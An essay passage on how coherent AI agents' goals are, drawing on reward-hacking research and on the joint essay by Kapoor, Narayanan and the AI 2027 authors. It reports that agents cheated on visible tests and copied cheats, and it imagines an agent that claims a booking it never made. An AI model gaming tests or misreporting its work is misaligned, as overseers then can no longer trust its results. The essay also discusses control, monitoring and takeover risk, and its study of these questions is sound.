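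The agents may instead have had a steadier goal of getting their work accepted. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, or scoring well through actions the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, which requires reasoning about what will score well. The boat that circled for points was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. Vaid's results fit both descriptions. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it, which looks like reward-seeking. But in another experiment, most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, which looks more like imitation.

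### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint essay with three of the writers of AI 2027, based on a first draft by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. The two sides agree surprisingly closely about present systems. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They imagine an agent that gets distracted by the airline's website, fails to book anything, and then lies and says it did.

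They also agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. AI 2027 predicted that AI would automate AI research and then improve very quickly. At the time, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. The AI 2027 authors expect developers to fix AI's strange failures, probably within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.

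Neither side argues that today's agents are safe because their agency is weak. "AI 2027" warns about later systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people's ability to control whatever systems exist. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and to keep AI from controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.

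### Policies that depend on the answer

The joint essay's shared proposals make sense whether or not agents are coherent. The essay recommends that AI companies disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors check them. It also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and government monitoring for any company secretly using AI to improve its own AI very quickly.

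Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI 2027 about how much depends on alignment. AI 2027 argues that it is extremely important to solve alignment before strong AGI arrives, because other controls would probably fail against systems much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor want several kinds of defence. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected of these. A resilient society limits the damage when something goes wrong, for example by improving the security of its computer systems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI can buy time, but they criticise those who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

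Narayanan and Kapoor's sharpest disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is over nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning the release of models that anyone can download. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. If most products rely on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They favour competition and open models, but they acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

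Weak agency would matter most to policy on publishing models. Today's weak agency is a better argument for selling access to agents than for publishing the models behind them. A company that sells access to an agent can withdraw it when the evidence changes, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Any of them can train it further or build it a better scaffold, so a model that can't pursue a goal for long when it is published may be able to later.
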